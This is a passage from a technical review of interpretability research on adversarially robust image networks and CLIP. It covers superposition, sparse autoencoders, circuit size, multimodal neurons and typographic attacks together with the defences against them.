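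Robust training favours some directions over others, even though an adversary can perturb an image in any direction. The explanation resembles the calculation for the toy model. Suppose the objective is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the gradient's length. The network has to react to some changes along the surface to tell a cat from a dog, so shrinking the gradient there can make classification worse. Reacting to changes off the surface doesn't reduce the loss on natural images, so the optimiser can remove those reactions with little effect on that loss.

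Srinivas and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods and at many strengths, using ten random seeds for each setting. They estimated the image surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and measured how much random changes along and off the surface affected the classifier's output. To measure how natural a gradient looks, they compared it with the corresponding direction from a diffusion model using LPIPS, an image-similarity score that is computed from another network's activations and agrees well with human judgements.

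They found three regimes as the robustness term grew stronger:

- With weak robustness, the networks are accurate but react more to changes off the surface than to changes along it, and their gradients look like noise.
- With what they call Bayes-aligned robustness, the reaction to off-surface changes has fallen below the reaction to changes along the surface. Accuracy is still high, and the gradients are most similar to those of the diffusion model.
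- With excessive robustness, the networks also stop reacting to changes along the surface. Accuracy drops steeply and the gradients become less natural again.

On a 64×64-pixel version of ImageNet, the similarity also rose and then fell. The middle regime is consistent with the finding of Aggarwal and colleagues that aligned gradients need not reduce accuracy. The excessive regime corresponds to a budget above 1 in the toy model, where the adversary could reverse even the strong feature.

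Srinivas and colleagues have not proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness in deep networks. They have only the argument above and their measurements. The link between the signal and human perception is also a hypothesis, which they support with the similarity scores and a small experiment that places a letter "A" as a distractor next to a handwritten digit. Even the standard network in that experiment reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, but the difference was much larger for the robust network. Srinivas and colleagues also note that a dataset with many diverse categories may have no distractor, because almost any background gives some information about the category. That could well be true of ImageNet. The theory is about the gradients of class scores, so it doesn't explain why a single unit in the last layer would correspond to something as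 specific as stripes.

### CLIP encoders after adversarial fine-tuning

All the networks so far learned from labels. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, applied adversarial training to the image encoders of finished CLIP models. One of their methods, FARE, uses no labels or captions. With $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ for the original encoder and $\phi$ for the copy in training, it minimises

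$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta)\|_2^2$$

over ImageNet photographs, where no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon = 4/255$. The new encoder has to give a perturbed image the same vector that the old encoder gave the clean one.

This comparison is unusually well controlled because the original and the copy share the same architecture and the same first training run, including its data and random seed. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the copy would match the original from the start, so the loss would be zero and training would change nothing. Any change in the encoder therefore comes from training it to be robust on these photographs.

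Croce and colleagues started with a grey image and adjusted its pixels to maximise the cosine similarity between its vector and a photograph's. The original CLIP encoder produced noise, while the robust encoder produced a picture with the photograph's main content. The robust encoder still works with CLIP's text encoder, so they could also match an image to a caption's vector. This "text inversion" produced recognisable images, including people and famous paintings that the model had memorised. The same optimisation failed with the original encoder, so the robust objective can make a representation easier to turn into a recognisable image, even when that representation came from captions.

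They also used the NIGHTS dataset, in which people saw a reference image and two alternatives and chose the alternative more similar to the reference. An encoder does the same task by comparing the images' vectors, and random choices would agree with people half the time.

| Encoder | Original | After FARE | Original, attacked | After FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 71.8% |
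| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 90.9% | 1.1% | 72.2% |

The attack changes each pixel value of the reference image by at most 4/255. Croce and colleagues found that the robust CLIP encoders agreed with people more often than the original encoders did, even without the attack. The self-supervised DINO encoder started with higher agreement and improved by less than a percentage point, so the size of the benefit depends on the encoder's original training. These figures are stronger evidence than selected pictures, but they concern whole output vectors and don't show what any one unit represents.

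### Whether people understand the units better

A unit is useful for explaining a network by its parts if a person can predict when the unit will be active. To test this directly, researchers could show participants several photographs that activate a unit strongly and several that barely activate it, then ask which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The robust objective would have made units easier to understand if participants did better with randomly chosen units of a robust ResNet-50 than with those of a standard one, and if that difference was larger than the difference between two standard networks with different seeds.

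None of the experiments described above included this test. Engstrom and colleagues came closest. For each of two randomly chosen units in a robust network, they showed the optimiser's image next to the test photographs that activated the unit most and least. The same content appeared in the optimiser's image and the photographs with the highest activations. They didn't show this comparison for the standard network.

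The omission matters because a generated picture depends on more than what a unit responds to in photographs. A unit in a standard network might respond reliably to photographs of striped animals, while an optimiser that can change every pixel freely finds a noise pattern that activates it even more. The generated picture would then be unreadable, but participants who saw only photographs could still predict the unit's activity well. Robust training may give units more consistent meanings, perhaps because fewer features share each neuron, or it may mostly remove the noise patterns that also activate them. Running the test with photographs as examples, and again with generated images, would help distinguish these explanations. If robust training mainly removes the noise patterns, participants should predict the robust network's units better than the standard network's only when the examples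 are generated.

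## Robust ResNets: whether fewer features share each neuron

Robust networks may have clearer neurons because fewer features share each one. This idea goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who noticed that attackers can exploit superposition. If a network can only become robust by giving up some of its overlapping features, adversarial training should leave it with fewer features, lower accuracy and clearer neurons. Robust ResNets do lose accuracy and produce more recognisable pictures, so the hypothesis could explain both.

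Superposition makes some neurons respond to several features, but this can also happen without superposition. Suppose two features in a two-neuron layer have directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. Adversarial training could therefore reduce superposition and still leave individual neurons hard to interpret.

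### How overlap helps an attacker

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe the mechanism with a sum. Let feature $i$ have activation $a_i$ and a direction $f_i$ of length one, and let $h$ be the layer's activation vector. A later layer that reads feature $j$ with a dot product gets, apart from a constant,

$$f_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(f_i \cdot f_j).$$

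The sum on the right is the interference. On ordinary images few features are active, so a negative bias can remove the interference. But an attacker can change many features by small amounts $\delta_i$, chosen so that every term $\delta_i\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$ has the same sign. The attacker can repeat this at every layer, because false activations in one layer are inputs to the next.

The size of the benefit depends on how the attack is limited. In the pentagon from the first section, each feature overlaps with two others by 0.31 and with two by −0.81. If the attacker can change the five inputs by a total $\ell_2$ length of 0.3, the best attack moves one feature's reading by

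$$0.3 \times \sqrt{1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2} \approx 0.47.$$

Without overlap, an attack with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 0.3 could move the reading by only 0.3. If each input can instead change by up to 0.3, the reading can move by 0.97. In general, when $n$ directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, overlap makes an $\ell_2$ attack $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as strong, before any ReLU. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this factor is 2.2.

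Elhage and colleagues tested their toy models with adversarial attacks 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as long as the input. They were reluctant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability superposition explains, since other good theories of adversarial examples don't involve it.

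### Changing the overlap and changing the robustness

Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments with toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. Its length is close to one if the model represents the feature and close to zero if it doesn't. The sum of all squared entries of $W$ is therefore roughly the number of represented features, and dividing it by 20 gives the number per dimension.

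The researchers controlled superposition by varying how often features were active, because overlap between features adds less error when they are rarely active. They trained 30 models on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. Models with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then trained new models on the same kinds of data, with half of the loss computed on attacked inputs. These robust models had fewer features per dimension than standard models trained on equally sparse data. In one pair of models they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard model as in the robust one.

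In toy models, more superposition makes a model more vulnerable to attacks, and training it to resist attacks reduces superposition. But models trained this way were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

These toy models reconstruct their inputs and don't classify anything. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, looked for the same mechanism in image classifiers by forcing classes to overlap. They trained vision transformers from scratch and inserted a narrow layer of $m$ numbers before the classification head. With ten classes and $m = 2$, the ten weight vectors $w_c$ in the head have to overlap. An attack that changes the answer from class $s$ to class $t$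 should then also change the score of every other class $c$, in proportion to

$$w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s).$$

For example, an attack that made a network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Across successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 for $m = 2$ and 0.16 for $m = 10$. Overlap therefore explains much of what an attack does when the layer is very narrow, but it explained little at $m = 10$, where attacks also succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they don't claim that vulnerability requires it. They leave the effect of adversarial training on these arrangements to future work.

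### Sparse autoencoders on robust ResNet-18s

Nobody knows the true features of a ResNet trained on photographs, so researchers can't count them as they do in a toy model. Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as an indirect measure. They took existing ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5 and trained SAEs on the outputs of the four stages. Each SAE's dictionary had eight times as many directions as the layer had channels. In this comparison they used TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active directions for each activation vector, and set $k$ to 8, 16 or 32. At the same $k$, the SAEs had lower reconstruction error on the more robust networks.

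Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition. When a layer has more features, the SAE has more to learn, more features are active at once, and their directions are packed more densely, which makes them harder to tell apart. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that another change in the network could lower the error, but say they have no hypothesis for what it might be.

Less varied activations could also explain the lower SAE error. Suppose two layers each have 512 channels with the same mean and variance. In layer A every channel varies independently, while in layer B all the variation lies along eight orthogonal directions. An SAE with $k = 8$ can reconstruct layer B perfectly but layer A only poorly, although neither layer has any superposition. A robust network could become more like layer B by discarding information about the image, which would also fit its lower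 accuracy. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations before training the SAEs, but this doesn't remove the difference between A and B. Lower error is therefore good evidence that the activations are simpler, but weaker evidence that fewer features overlap. Chance is a less likely explanation for a trend over four budgets than for a difference between two networks, but Gorton and Lewis report no comparison of standard ResNet-18s with different seeds.

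They also call the networks ResNet-18s but give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512, and Stevinson and colleagues also give 512 for its last stage. Either the name or the widths must be wrong. The trend across budgets doesn't depend on which, as long as all four networks have the same architecture. But the error affects how to interpret the feature counts, because 351 active features would be a large number for a layer with 512 channels and a modest one for a layer with 2,048.

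That count comes from another experiment, in which Gorton and Lewis compared the average number of active SAE features on 100,000 unaltered images and 100,000 attacked images.

| Layer | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD attack (many steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
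| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The jump from 126 to 351 in the last stage is what the hypothesis predicts if an attack works by activating many interfering features. However, the SAE might need many directions to approximate any activation vector unlike those in its training data. The one-step attack is a partial control because it also alters the pixels, and it barely changes the count in the last stage. But it is usually a weaker attack, so it may leave the final activations closer to normal. Photographs with heavy random noise or unfamiliar subjects would be a better control. Gorton and Lewis don't state which ResNet-18 they attacked, so we can't tell from the table whether adversarial training reduces the jump.

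### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used SAEs, but reached a different result with a different measure. For each SAE feature $i$, they add up its activation over many images and divide by the total for all features. This gives a share $p_i$. The number of effective features is

$$F = \exp\big(H(p)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

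where $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and $F$ is about 2.6, because one feature accounts for most of the activity. Dividing by the number of neurons $N$ gives the measure of superposition, $F/N$. In a layer with two neurons, the equal shares give 2 and the unequal shares give 1.3.

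Bereska and colleagues treat a ratio above 1 as superposition, but a ratio below 1 doesn't rule superposition out. With three neurons, the unequal shares give a ratio of 0.85, even though the four feature directions can't all be at right angles in three dimensions. The ratio reflects how evenly a layer uses its features but doesn't account for the angles between them.

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons. The values computed from SAE activations correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the models' weights. However, when the penalty on SAE activity was weak, the measured feature count kept growing as the dictionary grew, because the SAE split single features into several. The researchers therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical SAE settings.

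They then trained networks with and without PGD attacks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised the count in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on the task and the size of the network. If the superposition hypothesis held everywhere, adversarial training should always lower the count.

| Networks and task | Effective features after adversarial training |
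|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes of digits or clothes | up to twice as many |
| Small networks, ten classes of digits or clothes | up to 60% fewer, mainly in early layers |
| One hidden layer with 8 units or filters, digits | fewer for any number of classes |
| One hidden layer with 512 units or 64 filters, digits | more, even for ten classes |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | up to 50% fewer in early layers, up to four times as many in late layers |
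| ResNet-18 at a quarter of the width, CIFAR-10 | slightly fewer in early layers, no increase in late layers |

Bereska and colleagues call these outcomes abundance and scarcity. A network with spare capacity and an easy task can add features that help it resist attacks, while one with a hard task and little room has to drop some. Both trends were statistically clear in the pooled experiments, with some exceptions. On three-class tasks, moderate adversarial training often raised the number of features and strong training lowered it. Some fully connected networks had fewer features on two-class tasks than on three-class tasks. The account has no common scale for a task's demands and a network's capacity, so it can't predict the width at which the effect will change direction.

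### Whether the two results conflict

The two sets of experiments may belong to different regimes, because a ResNet-18 has to separate 1,000 categories on ImageNet and only ten on CIFAR-10. Bereska and colleagues' reasoning implies that the ImageNet network has much less spare capacity, so adversarial training should reduce the number of features it represents. Gorton and Lewis's results are consistent with this prediction but don't confirm it, because neither group applied its measure to the other's networks.

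The measures can also give conflicting results for the same layer. Adversarial training could lower reconstruction error at fixed $k$ while raising $F$, because the error depends on how many features one image needs, whereas $F$ depends on how many the whole set of images uses. Suppose a standard layer has ten features, all active at varying strengths on every image, and its robust counterpart has 100 features, only one of which is active on any given image. If every feature is used equally, $F$ rises from 10 to 100. Yet an SAE with $k = 8$ can reconstruct the robust layer perfectly and will generally leave some error on the standard one.

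Bereska and colleagues say their findings contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. The findings count against the claim that a network can become robust only by representing fewer features. They are weaker evidence against the interference mechanism, because a network could add features and still arrange them so that an attacker gains less from their overlap. To test this, researchers would need to measure the angles between features as well as how many there are. Computing both the error and $F$ for standard and robust ImageNet networks of several widths would show whether the regimes explain the disagreement.

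### Which features disappear

When adversarial training reduces superposition, the model may be representing fewer features or moving their directions further apart. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the 100-feature toy models to find out which. At four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained models represented fewer features than the standard ones.

To see which features the models ignored, Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6 to represent robust features, and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. At all four levels, the adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The standard models kept all 100 features at the two highest levels, where features were active 12% and 10% of the time.

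The size of the attack relative to the data makes the exact match less surprising. When features are active 10% of the time, a typical input has about three active strong features, each with a value near 5.7. The average input has a length of roughly 9.5, and the attack can move an input by up to 10% of this average, or about 0.95. An active faint feature has a value of about 0.19. The attack can change it by five times that amount, so a model that represents it can make a much larger error than one that always outputs zero. The linear classifier in the previous section discarded weak features for a similar reason.

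Elimadi's experiment shows that dropping features can reduce superposition, and it links this account to the earlier one about robust and non-robust features. It doesn't establish that real ResNets work this way, because its models reconstruct inputs without labels and its strong features are 30 times as large as the faint ones. Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with the others, but this claim is hard to assess because the printed formula compares the 20 hidden units with one another instead of the 100 features. Dropping features also can't explain why the number of effective features grew in the late layers of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

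### Whether cleaner features mean smaller circuits

Cleaner features would be most useful if they also made a network's computation easier to trace. A circuit is a set of connections in a network that is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether adversarial training makes circuits smaller. The test used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, so the result doesn't directly apply to image classifiers.

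The design controls for much of what usually differs between standard and robust networks. Elimadi continued training copies of one trained model on the same billion tokens of text in the same order. One copy was trained with the ordinary objective. For the others, part of the loss came from inputs whose token vectors an attack had perturbed. The behaviour under study was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, which all the copies did more than 99% of the time.

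In the main comparison, 1,612 SAE features were active at the relevant words in the standard model and 1,196 in the robust one, a reduction of 26%. SAE reconstruction error was also 2.65% lower in the robust model. To measure circuit size, Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections between the model's components by their estimated effect and kept only the top $k$. The remaining connections carried values from a sentence with the names swapped. If $Y$ is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong names, the circuit's faithfulness is

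$$\frac{Y_k - Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{full}} - Y_{\text{swapped}}},$$

which is 1 when the circuit does as well as the full model.

| Faithfulness required | Connections, standard model | Connections, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model had no advantage at 85% faithfulness or below, despite its simpler features. The fourfold difference in connections needed at 90% comes from a small difference in faithfulness. With 1,000 connections, the robust model reached 91% and the standard model 87%. The standard model rose only to 89% with 2,000 and 90% with 4,000. The gap at 95% is more convincing, because with 2,000 connections the robust model reached 97% and the standard model 89%.

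Elimadi found the same pattern at 90% and 95% in all four robust models that passed a robustness check, and in another pair of models trained on different text. The four robust models were all compared with the same standard model, so the other pair is better evidence that the difference isn't specific to one training run. The ranking of connections is also approximate, and a different search could find smaller circuits in either model.

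Elimadi cites related results on images, including the finding by Chalasani and colleagues (2020) that adversarially trained networks have sparser attributions, meaning that fewer parts of the input account for most of the answer. That finding doesn't measure the size of the circuit that processes the input. A comparable test on images would need a standard and a robust ResNet with equal accuracy, because a less accurate network may use fewer features for that reason alone. On another task in Elimadi's experiment, choosing a year later than a given one, the robust model used 36% fewer features but also performed worse. The CIFAR-10 networks that Aggarwal and colleagues trained with a budget of 1/255 would suit this test because they were as accurate as the standard network.

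## CLIP's multimodal neurons and what produced them

Adversarial training alters the images, but the target is still one label from a fixed list. CLIP's image encoder learns from web captions, which mention people, places, moods and brands as well as objects. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP's ResNets that respond to such subjects in several visual forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". The researchers called these neurons multimodal and compared them with neurons in the human brain that respond to an actress's photograph, a drawing of her and her written name.

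The word "multimodal" can mislead because CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels, so its neurons can respond to text only when the text is visible in the picture. The text encoder influences these neurons only through training. The loss directly rewards similar vectors for a photograph of Spider-Man and a typed caption about him. The finding is interesting because the loss doesn't directly reward using one neuron for both a photograph of Spider-Man and a photograph of the printed word "Spider-Man".

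### How the neurons came to light

Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models, focusing on RN50x4, an enlarged ResNet-50 with 2,560 neurons in that layer. For each neuron, they looked at the dataset images and the English words, drawn as images, that activated it most, along with pictures an optimiser generated to activate it.

Ordinary optimisation works badly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, because it tends to blend them or to produce only one. Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualisation, which steers the optimiser towards a theme such as faces or text. They first fitted a linear classifier, with weights $w$, to tell images of the theme from other images using the activations of an early layer. If $g(x)$ stands for those activations and $f$ for the rest of the computation up to the neuron, the optimiser maximises

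$$f(g(x)) + w^\top\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second term is large when the early activations that belong to the theme are also the ones that raise the neuron's activation. These pictures are useful for comparing what a neuron responds to within each theme. However, the face theme will push any neuron's picture towards a face, so a face in the picture is weak evidence that the neuron responds to faces in photographs. Engstrom and colleagues raised a similar objection to visualisations that favour natural images.

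The dataset images and the drawn words don't have this problem. Goh and colleagues also checked how typical the clear cases were by classifying a sample of 50 neurons. They judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense on its own, and 6% remained unexplained. They made these judgements themselves and didn't do the same for a network trained on labels.

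Goh and colleagues contrasted the Spider-Man neuron with a person detector from Inception v1, an older convolutional network that learned from labels. The detector responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. This comparison covers only two neurons, and their networks differ in data and architecture as well as objective. Goh and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier models may contain undiscovered multimodal neurons.

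### People, regions and emotions

CLIP uses combinations of neurons to represent most of the people it can identify, but a few have a neuron of their own. Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model. To measure how selective this neuron was, they divided its range of activations into equal intervals and sorted about 650 images from those intervals into categories by hand. More than 90% of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations related to Trump. They also compared the neuron's median activation for various people, using web photographs of each person giving speeches. Trump's associates, such as Mike Pence, activated it too, but less strongly.

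The first test estimates the neuron's precision, which is the probability that an image belongs to a category given the neuron's activation. Precision can be high even if the neuron misses most pictures of the person. Suppose a million images include 1,000 of Trump, and the neuron's activation exceeds the threshold for 100 of these and for five other images. Its precision is 95%, but it has detected only a tenth of the Trump pictures. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their plots don't show how much a neuron misses, which is partly why they added the second test.

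Region neurons respond to the names of places, their architecture and clothing, and the faces of people who live there. Many also respond to the matching part of an unlabelled world map. For each of 64 neurons in RN50x4, the five drawn words that activated it most were all geographic. Goh and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all the neurons are regional, or up to 8% on a looser definition. Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can mislead. One region neuron responds most to the word "Ghana", and its highest activations come from flags, country names and similar signs of place, but at medium activations, which are far more common, it seems to respond mostly to people's ethnicity.

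CLIP has dozens of emotion neurons. A happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy", and a surprise neuron responds to wide-eyed faces and "OMG!". Other neurons combine subjects in ways that reflect stereotypes. For example, a terrorism neuron also responds to the Middle East.

The subjects that have their own neuron vary between models. All four models have one for Australia, but some have none for the United Kingdom and seem to include it in a neuron for Europe. A neuron found in one CLIP network may therefore be missing from another, even if the other has many neurons of the same general kind. Because the models differ in size, this comparison can't show how much of the variation is due to chance.

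### How the neurons combine into an answer

Goh and colleagues fitted a linear ImageNet classifier to CLIP's neurons, using only about three neurons per class. The correct class was among its five highest scores for 56.4% of images, which is poor by current standards but high for so few neurons. Classes can share neurons. For example, a neuron for dogs in general adds to the scores of many breeds.

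Without a fitted layer, and if we ignore how activations vary across the image, CLIP's score for an image and a caption is

$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^\top W x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|},$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ holds the activations of the image neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the caption's vector and $W$ is a matrix of trained weights. For a fixed caption, $W x_{\text{text}}$ is a list of weights, one for each image neuron, so every caption defines its own linear classifier.

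Goh and colleagues computed these weights for captions such as "i am feeling bored" and looked for a few neurons that accounted for most of the difference between emotions. "Bored" came out as a relaxed neuron plus a grumpy one, and "jealous" as success plus grumpy. They edited these lists by hand to remove neurons that respond to pairs of letters. To check the formula, they gave the network a blank image, raised the activation of the most important neuron for each emotion, and found that the score of the matching word rose. This confirms that the neuron can raise the score, but not that CLIP relies on the same neurons when it classifies a photograph of a bored person. Testing that would require removing the neurons and checking whether the score falls.

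### Written words that change the classification

If one neuron responds to both an object and its written name, a linear classifier that reads the neuron can't tell which of them is in the picture. In a hypothetical classifier with two classes, the score for "chihuahua" is the activation of a dog neuron, and the score for "piggy bank" is the activation of a money neuron. A photograph of a chihuahua gives activations of 3 and 0, so the softmax gives "chihuahua" a probability of 95%. If someone writes dollar signs across the photograph and the money neuron's activation rises to 5, that probability falls to 12%, even though the dog neuron's activation is still 3.

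Goh and colleagues tested this attack on 1,000 ImageNet test images, using RN50x4 with a fitted linear classifier. They wrote a short text at the same eight places in each image and counted the attack as a success only if the prediction changed to the intended class. Without added text, the classifier labeled 74.2% of the images correctly.

| Intended class | Text added to the image | Pixels changed | Success rate |
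|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Their best attack succeeded on 97% of the images. They call these typographic attacks, and anyone with a marker pen can carry one out. The adversarial fine-tuning that Croce and colleagues applied to CLIP didn't train against these attacks, because it allowed only tiny changes to each pixel.

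Goh and colleagues reported success rates for attacks they chose because they worked, so an arbitrary word would probably succeed less often. They found the texts for "waste container", "piggy bank" and "Siamese cat" by looking for neurons sensitive to particular words. The neuron for piggy banks, for example, also responds to "price" and "cheap". They found the other texts by trying the short names of ImageNet classes. Inspecting neurons led to effective attacks, which suggests that these neurons contribute to the errors. However, the researchers didn't remove the neurons and repeat the attacks, so other parts of the network might produce the same errors without them.

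### Attention heads that carry written words

Later work on vision transformers intervened on the parts that process text in the image. Each self-attention layer in these networks has several heads, and each head adds its own weighted mixture of the tokens to the token it is updating. CLIP's answer depends on the class token, so a written word can change the answer only if information about the word reaches that token.

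In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where this happens in five OpenCLIP models, which are openly available CLIP models, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. They wrote the name of a wrong class on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. They fitted two linear classifiers to the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99% in all the models. The increases came from the attention layers, while the MLPs tended to reduce both accuracies.

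To find the heads responsible, they placed text in a known position on 10,000 photographs. Let $A_t$ be the weight that a head gives to patch $t$ when it updates the class token. The head's score for one photograph is

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t}{\sum_{t} A_t},$$

the share of the weight on patches that falls on the text. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network, and accuracy for the written word began its sharp rise only after the layers that contained them.

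A high score shows where a head takes information from, but not what the head does with that information. Hufe and colleagues therefore zeroed heads' contributions to the class token, in order of score. They kept a head switched off only if this improved accuracy on the photographs with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. The final selection never included more than 10.1% of a model's heads.

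On the training images used for this search, accuracy under attack rose by more than 20 percentage points in all the models they evaluated. Gains on other collections, including photographs of real handwritten labels, reached 31 points. These collections are better evidence because the search chose the heads for their effect on the training images. On standard tests without misleading words, accuracy nearly always stayed within one point of the original, but ViT-L lost 1.74 points on a set of aircraft photographs and 1.17 on one of food photographs.

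In a further experiment, Hufe and colleagues kept the selected heads and changed only their attention weights. They set the weight each head gives to the class token itself to $\alpha$ and scaled the patch weights to add up to $1-\alpha$, keeping their relative proportions the same. Raising $\alpha$ weakened the written word's effect and lowering it strengthened the effect, as one would expect if these heads carry the word to the class token.

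The models lose more than the small drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs suggests. Models can usually classify a photograph of a dog or an aircraft without reading any text, so these tests barely measure the reading ability that the intervention removes. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend their "dyslexic" models for uses where the danger of misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading it.

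Earlier defences didn't require identifying which parts of the model cause the errors. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes several, including a learned transformation of CLIP's output, further training on images with misleading words, and a learned token placed before the class name in the caption. Intervening on a few attention heads gives more evidence about the mechanism because it tests whether the errors depend on those heads.

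Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, object that Hufe and colleagues didn't check what information the heads represent. They train a sparse dictionary, similar to that of a sparse autoencoder, with a separate encoder for each head. Images that activate a feature for cats resemble one another, while those that activate a feature for written words may have nothing in common except the lettering. Liu and colleagues therefore compute the average similarity of the CLIP vectors of the images that activate each feature, and look for heads whose features have low averages. They also use gradients to test whether the image patches containing text raise a feature's activation.

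Shifting the weight of the selected heads from the patches to the class token improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to 1%, across five CLIP transformers and four collections of attacked images. A version that suppresses a head only when its output is much larger than its usual output on images without text reduced this loss. The first of the two measures assumes that CLIP's vectors reflect an image's visual content more than its lettering. Typographic attacks call this assumption into question, but the result of the intervention doesn't depend on it, because the effect on accuracy was measured directly.

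The two sets of experiments suggest that the search procedure transfers among CLIP transformers, since the same search finds heads in networks of different sizes and suppressing those heads has the same kind of effect. Neither set tested whether a head at a given position has the same role in another network. Neither included a search of a transformer trained without captions, so the results don't show that these heads are specific to CLIP's objective.

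It is also unclear how the heads relate to the multimodal neurons in CLIP's ResNets. Liu and colleagues describe a feature that groups the brand name "Tamron" with "Tabor", which is spelled similarly but has a different meaning, while the piggy-bank neuron groups words with related meanings. Perhaps the heads transfer information about letters, and later parts of the network relate the letters to a subject. Goh and colleagues also found spelling neurons in the ResNets, including one for words that end in "-ing", so one layer can contain information about both spelling and meaning.

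### Concepts in transformers with and without captions

Comparing two transformers makes it easier to judge whether caption training produces different neurons. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, made this comparison by generating images that activate individual hidden units of the MLPs. They chose these units because the same procedure gave unreadable images for the narrower vectors inside the attention layers. The optimiser raised a unit's total activation over all patches. Random shifts, colour changes, noise and a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels kept the image from becoming a meaningless pattern. They showed each result beside the ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most.

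Some units in the CLIP-trained transformers seemed to match parts of captions other than the names of objects:

- A unit in the fifth layer responds to pictures made up of separate images with sharp boundaries between them, such as two views of an airport. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest a link to phrases like "before and after".
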